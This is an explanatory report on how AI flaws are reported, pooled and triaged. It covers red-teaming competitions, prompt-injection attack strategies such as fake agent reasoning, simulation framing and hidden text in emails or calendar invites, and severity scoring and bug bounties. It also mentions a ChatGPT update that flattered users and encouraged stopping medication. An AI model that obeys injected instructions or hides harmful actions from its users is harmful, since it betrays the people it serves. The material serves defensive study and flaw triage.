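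Child-safety organisations recommended splitting the report in two. The tester would ask a specialist body, such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States or the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain, how to submit the evidence. A second report, without the prompts or images, would go through FLARE-AI. Some experts wanted to remove the free-text boxes from this second report, leaving little more than the model's name and a note that the risk existed.

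FLARE-AI is stricter, blocking these reports and directing the tester to the appropriate authorities. Because people may describe the same problem in different ways, the guidance also appears when they select related categories, such as harm to children. Blocking keeps the material out of the reporting system, but the developer, the only party that can repair the model, then has to learn about the flaw some other way. The researchers don't cover individual countries' laws, so a tester still needs local advice on what to do with anything already saved.

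### Testing and adoption

So far the researchers have tested mainly whether people can use the form. Security researchers tried early prototypes by reporting real flaws they had already found. They found some terms ambiguous, couldn't answer some questions and had nowhere to explain the files they uploaded, so the team changed the form. This is useful evidence about the design, but all 49 people consulted were experts, mostly from North American and European organisations. Ordinary users might struggle with questions that security researchers find easy.

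Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research to compare FLARE-AI with existing systems on reporting rates and the efficiency of triage and coordination. They also haven't shown that it shortens repair times. A better report should save an engineer time, but the repair may depend more on how hard the flaw is to fix and how much the developer cares about it.

The system launched as a public demo on July 1, 2026. Anyone could complete the form and download a report, but Zhu and colleagues said at the launch that only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly. Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had advised on the design, but as of early October 2026, no AI developer appears to have announced that it accepts the system's reports.

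The clearest progress has been with one coordinator, the CERT Coordination Center. FLARE-AI connects to VINCE, the center's platform for handling software vulnerabilities, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. The center's specialists review each report and, if it warrants action, contact the affected developers and the companies that build on their models. A report could therefore reach a developer that has never adopted the form, although the extra step may add delay.

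In *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, 2026), Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the AI testing company Humane Intelligence, says that such reporting schemes need the backing of credible, authoritative organisations and must cope with a flood of minor reports. A bill in the US Congress could provide some of that authority. Representatives Deborah Ross, Jeff Hurd and Don Beyer announced it in June 2026, after consulting members of the FLARE-AI group. It would require the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop standards for reporting AI flaws and to maintain a central database of those flaws.

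## How thousands of attempts are reduced to common patterns

A developer can read flaw reports one by one if a few arrive each day, but a red-teaming competition can produce hundreds of thousands of attempts in a few weeks. Most fail or repeat earlier ones. The organisers have to work out which attempts succeeded, which are versions of the same attack, and which would also work on other models. Complaints from ordinary users need similar treatment.

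### The first large competitions

The first big public exercise was at DEF CON 31 in August 2023, a year before the OLMo event. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists eight developers whose models were tested, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Participants chose from 21 challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number or to invent a US law. *Generative Red Team Challenge*, the organisers' slides of initial data, reports that 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations over two and a half days. They submitted 6,384 of these for grading, and the graders accepted 2,702. The slides give the acceptance rate as 45.39%, but 2,702 is 42.3% of 6,384.

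Success depended heavily on the challenge. ITPro Today reports that graders accepted 76% of the submissions for faulty maths and 61% for made-up geography, but only 20% for getting a model to excuse human rights violations. Participants submitted a conversation only when they believed they had succeeded, and the success rate across all conversations was about 15%. The most promising approach was to ask a question that contained a false claim, which the models often accepted and elaborated on. The well-known trick of telling a model to ignore its previous instructions failed in all 580 tries.

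OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints the summary of the organisers' 2024 transparency report. According to the summary, the data didn't show which vendor's model wrote each reply. Some vendors also supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied products with extra layers of protection. The analysis could therefore describe how language models in general tend to fail, but it couldn't give a developer a list of its own model's flaws.

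Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran an agent challenge with the UK AISI from March 8 to April 6, 2025. Participants tried to make AI agents break their own rules in 44 specified ways, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records or selling insulin above the legal price. The organizers tracked which of 22 models each agent ran on, but participants couldn't see the models' names. An automated judge gave the first verdict, and participants could appeal to human experts at the UK institute and its US counterpart. Gray Swan (2025) reported 1.8 million attempts, 62,000 successes and $171,800 in prizes.

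*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper on the challenge, explains how the organisers turned these successes into a *benchmark*, a fixed set of attacks for testing other models. They first rechecked the successes with a stricter automated judge, then took up to five attacks for each combination of model and target behaviour. This limit kept the most popular targets from dominating the benchmark. With 22 models and 44 behaviours, the maximum was 4,840 attacks. The final set had 4,700, so nearly every combination had all five.

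The organisers tested 19 models on the benchmark, including some that had not been in the competition. The models broke their rules on 20% to 60% of the behaviours when the organisers used one attack per behaviour, and most came close to 100% with ten. The organisers planned to keep the leaderboard private, partly so that developers couldn't tune their models to known attacks.

### Judging the attempts

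In the 2025 challenge, indirect prompt injection succeeded in 27.1% of sessions on average, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. A later Gray Swan competition covered only indirect injection. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe how they analysed the results.

Over three weeks, 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios, competing for $40,000 in prizes. In one scenario, an agent sorting a user's email opened a marketing message with hidden instructions to mark a critical contract deadline as read. Eighteen scenarios involved agents using tools such as email, 15 involved coding agents, and eight involved agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard.

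A successful attack usually had to make the agent take the harmful action and also keep the user from noticing. Users tend to read only an agent's final message, so an attack that leaves no trace there can go undetected. Two automatic judges checked the two parts:

- The *tool check* was a conventional program. It compared what the agent did with the target action, such as a particular function call, a changed file or a click on a particular button.
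- The *response check* was a language model that read the agent's final message. It gave scores from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, which always included whether the message gave the attack away.

Thirty-two scenarios used both judges, seven used only the tool check, and two used only the response check.

Because a successful attack must also be concealed, success rates are lower than the rates of harmful action. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable model, Dziemian and colleagues give a pass rate of about 16% for the tool check and 53% for both checks together. The 53% makes sense only as a share of the attacks that passed the tool check, since 53% of 16% is 8.5%, the model's overall success rate. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, the corresponding share was 24% and the overall success rate 0.5%. By the same arithmetic, Opus took the harmful action in about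 2% of attempts, but its final message failed the response check in three quarters of those cases. A developer trying to prevent the action itself would want the rates of harmful action rather than the success rates.

### Duplicates and denominators

The researchers next removed duplicates using *hashing*, which computes a short fingerprint from a text, so that identical texts always have the same fingerprint. If the same attack appeared more than once against the same model in the same scenario, they kept one copy. Hashing is fast and almost never gives two different texts the same fingerprint, but changing a single comma produces a new one, so lightly edited copies stayed in the data.

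What remained were 271,588 *chats* and 67,634 *submissions*. In a chat, a participant tried an attack and saw how the agent responded, without a verdict. If the result looked promising, the participant could submit it for judging. There were 8,648 successes, which gives two possible attack success rates:

8,648 ÷ 271,588 chats = 3.2%

8,648 ÷ 67,634 submissions = 12.8%

Both rates are correct. The first is closer to how often an attempt works, and Dziemian and colleagues use it throughout. The second depends on how well participants could tell that an attack had worked before they asked for a verdict. If they had submitted half as many failures, the second rate would have been higher, even though the models would have been no weaker.

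The 2025 challenge recorded 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, or 3.4%, but the paper's table gives an average success rate of 12.7%. The paper defines its rate as successes divided by user sessions, so the table's rates can't be compared with the 3.2% from the later competition.

In the later competition, the share of chats in which an attack succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Robustness can also be measured by the number of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded. Despite the low rate per chat for Opus, determined participants beat it in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, or about a third. They beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

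### Grouping attacks by strategy

Two attacks can use the same idea without having any words in common. One might claim to come from a hotel's manager and another from a bank's IT department, but both impersonate someone with authority. Dziemian and colleagues therefore had a language model describe the ideas first, and then grouped the descriptions. They worked in six steps:

1. Google's Gemini 3 Flash labelled each submission with up to eight strategies and a short description of each, which produced more than 150,000 descriptions.
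2. An *embedding* model converted each description into a long list of numbers, in such a way that descriptions with similar meanings got similar numbers.
3. A method called *k-means* sorted the descriptions into nearly 1,000 groups. It starts with a chosen number of centre points, assigns every description to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups settle.
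4. Gemini 3 Flash read ten descriptions from each group and wrote a name and summary for the group.
5. A larger model, Gemini 3 Pro, condensed the groups into a short list, which the researchers inspected by hand and settled at 27 strategies.
6. The researchers assigned the 27 strategies back to all the attempts, including the failures, so that they could calculate a success rate for each.

The most successful strategy was to insert fake reasoning written to look like the agent's own thoughts, which worked in 4.3% of attempts. Telling the agent to switch off its critical thinking came next at 4.1%, followed by promises of reward or threats of punishment at 4.0%. The most common strategy, offering a plausible justification for the harmful action, appeared in about half of all attempts and succeeded 3.5% of the time. Appeals to emotion had the lowest success rate, at 1.6%.

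These differences are smaller than the ranking suggests. Twenty-four of the 27 strategies had success rates between 3.0% and 4.3%. Attempts had four labels on average, so the rate for fake reasoning also includes the effect of the other strategies combined with it. Isolating the effect of one strategy would require a control like the one in the Larder report. The labels are also a model's judgements, and the researchers could check the list of 27 strategies by hand but not the roughly one million labels on individual attempts.

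The rankings within each type of agent are more useful to a developer. Only one strategy, hiding a harmful command among harmless ones, made the top three for more than one type, so the strategies most dangerous to an email assistant may not be the most dangerous to a coding agent. Fake reasoning ranked high for the OpenAI and Anthropic models and for the open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. However, the organisers had switched off step-by-step reasoning in most of the models, and they don't know whether the strategy works as well with it on.

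### Finding near-identical attacks

A strategy is a broad category, so the researchers also searched for individual attack texts that worked widely with only a few words changed. For this they embedded the text of the successful attacks and measured how alike each pair was by *cosine similarity*:

similarity = (**a** · **b**) ÷ (|**a**| |**b**|)

Here **a** and **b** are the lists of numbers for two attacks. The top of the fraction multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results, and the bottom multiplies their lengths as vectors. If **a** were (3, 4) and **b** were (4, 3), the top would be 24 and the bottom 5 × 5 = 25, giving a similarity of 0.96. Identical lists score 1. The real lists had 768 numbers each.

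The researchers linked any two attacks with a similarity above 0.8. Attacks joined by links, directly or through others, formed a family, and they kept the families that spanned at least three scenarios. Five remained:

| Type of attack | Attacks | Scenarios | Models | Contributors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presents the situation as a simulation, with the attacker's text as its controls | 63 | 21 | 9 | 1 |
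| Imitates a formal document that replaces the agent's rules | 11 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Uses visual formatting to make new rules look like top priority | 18 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Assigns the agent an invented ethical or behavioural mode | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Opens with harmless content, then adds commands | 19 | 3 | 9 | 9 |

The simulation family succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine of the 13 models. Dziemian and colleagues take this as a sign that the weakness lies in something the models share, such as how developers train them to follow instructions. Someone doing triage could therefore handle 63 successful attacks as one problem with 63 examples.

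The 63 attacks can have succeeded in at most a third of the 189 combinations of 21 scenarios and nine models, so the table doesn't show that one text broke all nine models in every scenario. A family can also include two attacks that aren't very similar, as long as intermediate versions link them. The boundaries of a family depend on the threshold. The 2025 challenge used a similar search with a stricter threshold of 0.9, so the two competitions' numbers of families aren't comparable.

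### Why some attacks spread to other models

To test how well attacks transfer between models, the researchers sampled up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario. They reran all 2,679 on the 13 original models and two others, but left out the computer-use scenarios for models that can't process images. In the resulting *transfer matrix*, each row is the model an attack originally beat, each column is a model it was retried on, and each cell gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

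In the matrix, attacks that had beaten a more robust model tended to transfer more widely. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on every other model, 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, succeeded 0% of the time on Opus and 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 25% to 64% of the time on the more vulnerable models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports the same tendency in the earlier challenge, and also reports that models from one developer were often vulnerable to the same attacks.

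Dziemian and colleagues suggest that simple tricks are enough to beat a weak model, but an attack that gets past strong safety training has to exploit a more basic weakness in how models follow instructions, which other models are likely to share. Selection could also explain part of the effect, since an attack that works on a robust model will usually work on less robust ones, whatever the underlying reason.

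The sample is another reason for caution. Only 44 of the attacks came from Opus, compared with 344 from Gemini 2.5 Pro. With so few attacks, a transfer rate of 44% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 30% to 59%. The Opus attacks also came from the minority of scenarios in which anyone had beaten Opus, and those scenarios may have been easier on every model. Comparing the rows within a single scenario would help to distinguish strong attacks from easy scenarios. Participants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another, so some of the attacks had in effect already transferred before the experiment began.

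Even so, the pattern is useful for triage. If an outside tester beats the most robust model, other developers have good reason to try the attack on their own models. A new attack on a weak model is less likely to concern the makers of the strongest ones. But many of the attacks failed when the researchers repeated them, even on the models where they had originally worked. On the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked a second time.

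### What distorts the figures

The most active 50 participants, about a tenth of the total, accounted for roughly 88% of the activity, so the results largely describe what a few dozen skilled people chose to try. This concentration can skew the overall success rate. Suppose, for example, that one person makes 900 attempts on a model with a method that no longer works well and succeeds nine times, while another makes 100 attempts with a better method and succeeds 20 times. The pooled success rate is 2.9%, but the average of the two people's rates is 10.5%. A developer worried about skilled attackers should pay more attention to the second person's 20%.

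Copying has a similar effect. Four of the five families each came from a single participant, so their size reflects how often that person reused a successful text, not how many people discovered it independently. Dziemian and colleagues also noticed that some participants made many attempts with one strategy, which skews the success rates for strategies. They left these attempts in because they saw no clearly correct way to remove them. Counting each participant once per strategy would limit the distortion, but it would discard information about how reliably the strategy worked.

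Judging errors matter most for the strongest models. Only 0.5% of the about 12,000 attempts against Opus succeeded, or about 60, so a dozen wrong verdicts would change its success rate by a fifth. The tool check is hard to fool, but the response check relies on a model's score and a pass mark of 7, which the researchers took from earlier competitions without testing it on this data. They write that a score must exceed 7, but their sample scoring guides count 7 as a success.

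The attackers also had advantages that real ones usually lack. They could read the whole conversation leading up to the attack and knew which action the agent had to take. The organisers had also asked vendors to switch off the filters that normally guard their models. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the rates as an upper limit on how vulnerable the agents were within a single turn. The competition didn't test attackers who could adapt over several turns, who might do better.

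The ranking of the models is more trustworthy than their success rates. Most models faced between 130 and 160 different attackers, and the researchers found no clear link between a model's success rate and its number of attackers. The order also stayed largely stable throughout the competition. Anthropic, whose models did best, proposed the competition, and some of its staff co-wrote the paper. But participants saw only random names for the models, so they couldn't deliberately go easy on a particular one. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because GPT-5.1 joined only for the second main round and three models kept their step-by-step reasoning on.

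### Who receives the data

Each partner developer receives the full data on attacks against its own models and against the open-weight ones. The UK AISI and CAISI receive all the data. CAISI explains in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that it contributed to the method of analysis and will use the data to advise on future competitions and improve its own security measurements.

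The public gets much less. The organisers published the software for running the scenarios but only 95 of the attacks, all of which beat Qwen but didn't transfer to any closed model. Outside researchers can ask for an evaluation on the full benchmark. This arrangement lets researchers reproduce the test conditions while giving attackers very little that works on a commercial product.

Under this arrangement, Anthropic is the only developer that receives the attacks that beat Opus, although the transfer results show that these are the most likely to work on other models. All of the partners receive the attacks on open-weight models, but those on Qwen, at least, almost never work on the strongest closed models. A developer whose model is moderately robust would learn more from its competitors' data, but it has to get that data some other way. The two government institutes are the only outside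 recipients that can compare attacks across all the models.

### Patterns in reports from users

A competition logs every attempt, including the failures, but a developer collecting public complaints hears only from people who noticed a problem and reported it. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose a way to draw conclusions from such reports. Under their proposal, people affected by a particular AI system would describe their experiences, an administrator would combine the reports over time, and certain results would trigger action. The administrator could be the developer, an organisation that uses the system, or an outside body such as a charity.

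The third step separates the proposal from a bug bounty, which usually resolves reports one at a time. Dai and colleagues compare two US government databases. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the company concerned, which has to respond. Dai and colleagues know of no case where patterns in that database led to further enforcement, although academics have found worrying trends in it. The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System is instead used to find side effects that people report more often than expected. After doctors noticed heart inflammation following COVID-19 vaccination, analysis of the system's reports helped show that the risk was concentrated in younger men.

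AI companies have mostly relied on complaints on social media, which are less organised. In April 2025, OpenAI changed the model behind ChatGPT, and users began posting examples of it validating conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues think that likes and reposts aggregated the complaints by showing that many people had the same problem. That works for flaws that affect everyone and make entertaining posts. Around the same time, there were accounts on Reddit of people developing delusions during long use of ChatGPT, but Dai and colleagues point out that these did not bring a comparable public response. The cause was probably harder to fix, but they speculate that the accounts also came across as individual stories.

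A flaw that mainly affects one group of users is especially easy to miss in this way. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) offer a statistical test for finding such groups in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*. The test flags a group if its share of the reports is larger than its share of all users by some chosen factor.

Suppose Larder's Spanish-speaking users are 20% of all its users but file 35% of the reports. They are over-represented by a factor of 35 ÷ 20 = 1.75. They may suffer more failures than other users, or they may simply be readier to complain. The two explanations multiply:

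over-representation = relative risk × relative reporting

*Relative risk* is the group's rate of harm divided by the rate among all users. *Relative reporting* is the group's number of reports per case of harm, divided by the same ratio for all users. If the over-representation is at least β and the relative reporting is at most *b*, it follows that:

relative risk ≥ β ÷ *b*

If Spanish speakers file at most 1.25 times as many reports per failure as users in general, their relative risk is at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4, meaning they experience failures at least 40% more often than the average user.

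The result depends on *b*, which can't be estimated from the reports alone. If Spanish speakers could be twice as ready to report, the lower limit would fall to 1.75 ÷ 2 = 0.875, and the reports would no longer show that they were worse off. An administrator can try to estimate *b* by surveying a sample of users, including people who never complained. The test may also miss a group that rarely complains, even if that group suffers the most harm.

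With more detailed assumptions, the same data can give a minimum for the actual rate of harm. Dai and colleagues consider a group that reports at least 1.5 times as often as the population average. They assume that its unharmed members report at the average rate and its harmed members at twice that rate. The group's reporting rate would then equal the average if nobody in it had been harmed, and twice the average if everybody had. A rate of at least 1.5 times the average therefore means that at least half of the group was harmed.

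Administrators will also want to run the test again as new reports arrive. If they use an ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm grows with each check. Dai and colleagues instead use *sequential* tests, which keep the total chance of ever wrongly flagging a group below a set limit, however many times someone checks. They also correct for the number of groups, since testing hundreds of them would otherwise flag some by chance.

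They tried the method on mortgage decisions and vaccine reports, where earlier research had already identified the groups at higher risk. It found the same groups with a fraction of the data used in the original research. This is encouraging, but the test would be harder to apply to a chatbot, because the administrator must know each group's share of the population. A chatbot's developer may not know its users' ages or medical conditions, and an outside charity would know even less. A hospital collecting staff reports about an AI note-taking product could apply the test more easily, because it already knows how many people in each department use the product.

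## Which reports developers accept and how they rank them

A developer decides three things about a flaw report, which people often confuse: whether the reporting programme accepts that kind of flaw (*scope*), how much harm the flaw could do (*severity*), and how soon it has to be repaired (*urgency*). A flaw can be in scope without being urgent. In *When your AI Assistant has an evil twin*, the security firm WithSecure describes reporting a prompt injection in Google's Gemini assistant in May 2024. Google accepted it as an "abuse risk", then said a day later that it would not fix the problem for the time being. Anthropic rated the Fable 5 bypass as minor, but it was still urgent because both models were off sale.

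### What the main programmes pay for

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, launched in March 2026, covers harmful misuse that may not count as a conventional security vulnerability. It accepts reports that an attacker's text can make a user's agent leak data or do something harmful, if the attack works at least 50% of the time. It also accepts reports of agents taking forbidden actions on OpenAI's website at scale, leaks of the company's proprietary information, and ways around account bans.

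OpenAI's bug bounty programme excludes general jailbreaks, such as getting a model to use rude language or to repeat information that anyone could find with a search engine. OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a discrete fix. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*, the programme also pays only for bug fixes, not for "general product improvements".

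The 50% threshold makes reports quick to check. If an attack works half the time, five attempts will all fail only 3% of the time. Without such a rule, according to Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, staff who can't reproduce a flaw don't know whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the flaw appears about once in a hundred tries. A flaw that rare would fail to appear in 100 attempts 37% of the time.

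But the threshold is a poor measure of danger. An attacker who sends the same email to 10,000 people and succeeds 10% of the time would hijack 1,000 agents. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent succeeded about half the time, so it would have been a borderline case.

In its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, Google distinguishes security vulnerabilities, which are loopholes that need a fix, from abuse risks, which often come with useful features. Google may therefore keep the feature and add protection against large-scale misuse. When Google (2023) first published criteria for AI reports, it excluded harm that was already possible with other tools, such as getting an answer that was already online. Anthropic used similar reasoning to decide the severity of a report about Fable 5. Under Google's rule, the same reasoning would have excluded the report before anyone rated it.

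In October 2025, Google opened a separate reward programme for AI. It pays $20,000 for reports of "rogue actions", in which an attack makes an AI product change something in a victim's account, and $15,000 for reports of flaws that expose sensitive data to theft, according to Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*. Reports of flaws that allow model theft or help with phishing earn up to $5,000, and bonuses can raise the top reward to $30,000.

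SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues are out of scope. That seems to conflict with Longpre and colleagues' finding that Google accepts three of its four categories of prompt attack. The most likely explanation is that Google pays for the effects of a prompt injection, such as stolen data, and not for the injection alone. Microsoft's bounty for its Copilot assistant, which pays from $100 to $30,000, similarly requires each report to demonstrate a qualifying effect on security.

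### Why some jailbreaks earn $50,000 and most earn nothing

Google gave three reasons in 2024 for leaving jailbreaks out of its bounty programme. A jailbreak usually affects only the session of the person using it, so its effect on other users is hard to assess. Google pays the first person to report a flaw, but it is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same. Any model may also have infinitely many jailbreaks, which would make a complete repair impossible.

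The biology bounties avoid most of these problems by paying for something much narrower. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) set ten questions on biological and chemical safety and offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the model to answer all of them from a new chat without triggering moderation. The first team to do it with several prompts would get $10,000. The fixed questions gave testers a definite target, and paying only the first winner limited the cost of duplicates. Because the potential victims were the public, it didn't matter that the jailbreak affected only the tester's session.

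In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the bounty a permanent private programme and raised the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. It did not explain the increase. Jailbreaks may have become harder to find, or OpenAI may consider them more dangerous in newer models.

Anthropic has also raised its top reward, from $15,000 in 2024 to $25,000 in 2025 and $35,000 in 2026, although the earlier programmes also covered chemical and nuclear weapons. Under its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), accepted testers get free access to a copy of the company's latest model with its current classifiers. They try to get the model to answer a set of harmful biological questions Anthropic gives them. The payment depends on how detailed and accurate the answers are, so a jailbreak that produces confident but wrong answers earns little. This sensibly ties the reward to severity, but the grading rubric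 is internal, so testers have little basis for disputing a grade.

Anthropic takes reports of conventional security bugs through a different channel, so a tester has to classify a flaw before knowing where to send it. OpenAI transfers reports between its two programmes, so a wrong guess matters less there.

### The standard software score

For ordinary software, security teams usually rate severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each vulnerability a score from 0 to 10. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a non-profit association, maintains it. The scorer answers a set of questions about how easily an attacker could exploit the vulnerability and how much damage would follow. Version 3.1 converts the answers into numbers and combines them. If the damage stays within the vulnerable component, the formulas are:

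exploitability = 8.22 × *AV* × *AC* × *PR* × *UI*

impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*))

score = exploitability + impact, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

The four exploitability factors are:

- *AV*, the attack vector, is 0.85 if the attacker can strike over the internet and lower if they have to be nearby.
- *AC*, the attack complexity, is 0.77 if the attack works dependably and 0.44 if it needs conditions outside the attacker's control.
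- *PR*, the privileges required, is 0.85 if the attacker needs no account or special access.
- *UI*, user interaction, is 0.85 if the victim does nothing and 0.62 if the victim has to act, for example by clicking a link.

*C*, *I* and *A* stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0 for no loss, 0.22 for low loss and 0.56 for high loss.

Suppose hidden text in an email can make an assistant send a user's private files to an attacker, without the user clicking anything. The exploitability score is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. The attack affects only confidentiality, so the impact score is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60. The total rounds up to 7.5, which is High in CVSS. If the user had to click a link, the score would fall to 6.5, or Medium. The latest version, 4.0, uses more factors and replaces the formula with a lookup table.

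CVSS handles this example reasonably well because the harm is a conventional security breach. *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security*, from the bug bounty company Intigriti, argues that CVSS still suits many AI security findings but that AI safety needs scoring specific to each customer. Model behaviour causes three problems for CVSS.

One is how often an attack succeeds. The closest factor is attack complexity, which has only two values. An attack that works 5% of the time and one that works 60% of the time could both count as high complexity, in which case the email example would score 5.9 either way.

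The harm can also depend on who uses the output, and it may fall on people outside the system. If a universal jailbreak gives a would-be attacker accurate help with a biological weapon, nobody's files leak and the service keeps running. On a strict reading, *C*, *I* and *A* are all 0, so CVSS gives a score of 0 whatever the exploitability, even though OpenAI would pay $50,000 for the same flaw.

CVSS also assumes there is a particular component to score, but an AI flaw may arise from how several parts work together, as with OLMo and its filter. Google's bounty staff noticed that a problem may disappear and return as the company adjusts a model, so a score may be out of date before the repair team reads it.

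### Rating two flaws with a scheme for AI

Microsoft published a severity scheme for AI in 2023, saying it wanted outside researchers and its own engineers to have a common framework for discussing reports (*Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*). The scorer finds the type of vulnerability in a table and reads off the severity that matches its consequences, without using a formula.

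The consequences that determine severity depend on the type of flaw. Poisoning a model's training data is rated Critical if the model's output affects other users, but Low if it affects only the attacker. The rating for reconstructing a model by querying it depends on how confidential the model was. Microsoft treats extracting a system prompt as out of scope, whatever the prompt contains.

Two real attacks on AI assistants show how the scheme works. The first is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which an outsider could steal data by sending a single email, which the victim didn't have to click on (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*). The second is a flaw in Gemini that Viktor Markopoulos of the security firm FireTail found in 2025. He put characters that Gemini can read but people can't see into a calendar invitation. The calendar showed an ordinary meeting, but Gemini gave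 the user a false organiser and a different meeting link. Gemini is not a Microsoft product, so the rating for this flaw is hypothetical.

| Step | EchoLeak | Gemini invitation |
|---|---|---|
| Does the attack change the model or only its responses? | Only its responses | Only its responses |
| How does the attacker influence the responses? | Instructions in an email: prompt injection | Hidden text in an invitation: prompt injection |
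| Can the attacker take the user's data or perform privileged actions as the user? | Yes, take data | Not in this demonstration; the attacker changes what Gemini tells the user |
| Does the victim have to do anything? | No | Not relevant, because there is no data theft or privileged action |
| Rating | Critical | Content-related issue, with no severity level |

EchoLeak would have been rated Important, one level below Critical, if it had required a click. The Gemini flaw would also have been rated Critical if the hidden text had made Gemini send the user's contacts to the attacker without a click. The rating depends on the consequence and very little on the technique, so a tester who demonstrates only a harmless effect may get a much lower rating than the flaw deserves. Testers can demonstrate a serious effect without harming anyone by attacking their own accounts, which OpenAI's rules require.

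The table is quick to use, and a tester can predict the result. It handles harm to users' data better than CVSS handles other kinds of harm, but largely because it leaves those other kinds out. Microsoft assesses "content-related" issues separately, under its responsible AI principles, and the table has no levels for them, so a false meeting organiser and dangerous medical advice would get the same label. The table also has no scale for how often an attack succeeds, though Microsoft says it considers ease of exploitation too.

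Some companies have proposed numerical scores for AI instead. PointGuard AI's *AI Security Severity Index (AISSI)* combines five ratings, giving 25% of the weight to the importance of the affected system, 20% to how easily the problem spreads and 15% to the maturity of the threat. Although the score looks more precise than Microsoft's labels, it depends on PointGuard AI's choice of weights, and a developer with different priorities could reasonably choose others.

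### High severity does not guarantee a fast repair

Microsoft says that it always prioritises repairs of Important and Critical vulnerabilities, but this doesn't determine how long a repair takes. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft attempted to fix one flaw, EchoLeak, in April 2025 and found further security problems around it in May. Aim, the security firm that discovered EchoLeak, waited until June to publish.

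A later Copilot flaw took longer to fix. Varonis, another security firm, found that a specially made link could get Copilot to leak a user's data and plant false entries in its memory. Varonis reported it in December 2025, according to Rankiteo's *Microsoft*, and Microsoft patched it in August 2026. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) calls the flaw critical, although under Microsoft's table it would be Important if the victim had to open the link. Either rating should have given it high priority, yet the repair took about eight months, compared with one business day for CAISI's findings in ChatGPT Agent. Developers use severity to decide which flaw to work on first, but the date they finish can depend more on how difficult the repair is.

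### Reports that developers turned down

The Gemini invitation attack led to a public dispute after FireTail reported it in September 2025 and Google declined to act. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* quotes FireTail's account of Google's reasons. In that account, Google said that the attack "can only result in social engineering", meaning that it works by deceiving a person, and that a change would not make users less prone to such attacks.

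FireTail's chief executive, Jeremy Snider, replied that removing a means of deception does make users safer. He advised organisations to consider turning off Gemini's automatic access to email and calendars. FireTail had tried the technique on six assistants. Infopackets' *Google Dismisses 'ASCII Smuggling' Attack in Gemini* reports that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude blocked it by cleaning the input, while Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek did not.

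Google's classification is defensible. Under Microsoft's table, the demonstration would not have received a security level either, and the WithSecure case shows that Google had taken a similar view of deceptive prompt injections since 2024. Google's case for not fixing the flaw is weaker. A careful user can inspect an ordinary phishing message, but here the deceptive text is invisible and arrives through an assistant the user trusts. In *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, vict0ni, who found the flaw, adds that Gemini read the false details even if the user had not accepted the invitation. Three competitors had already blocked the technique, so a fix was evidently possible.

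Microsoft had repaired a more serious use of hidden characters a year earlier. In early 2024, the researcher Johann Rehberger showed the company that a malicious email could make Copilot collect a user's private information and hide it in a link. According to his account, Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot*, he reported the full attack in February and got permission to publish it in August. Much of the difference in how the two companies responded is probably because Rehberger's report demonstrated data theft, while the best-documented effect in FireTail's was false information.

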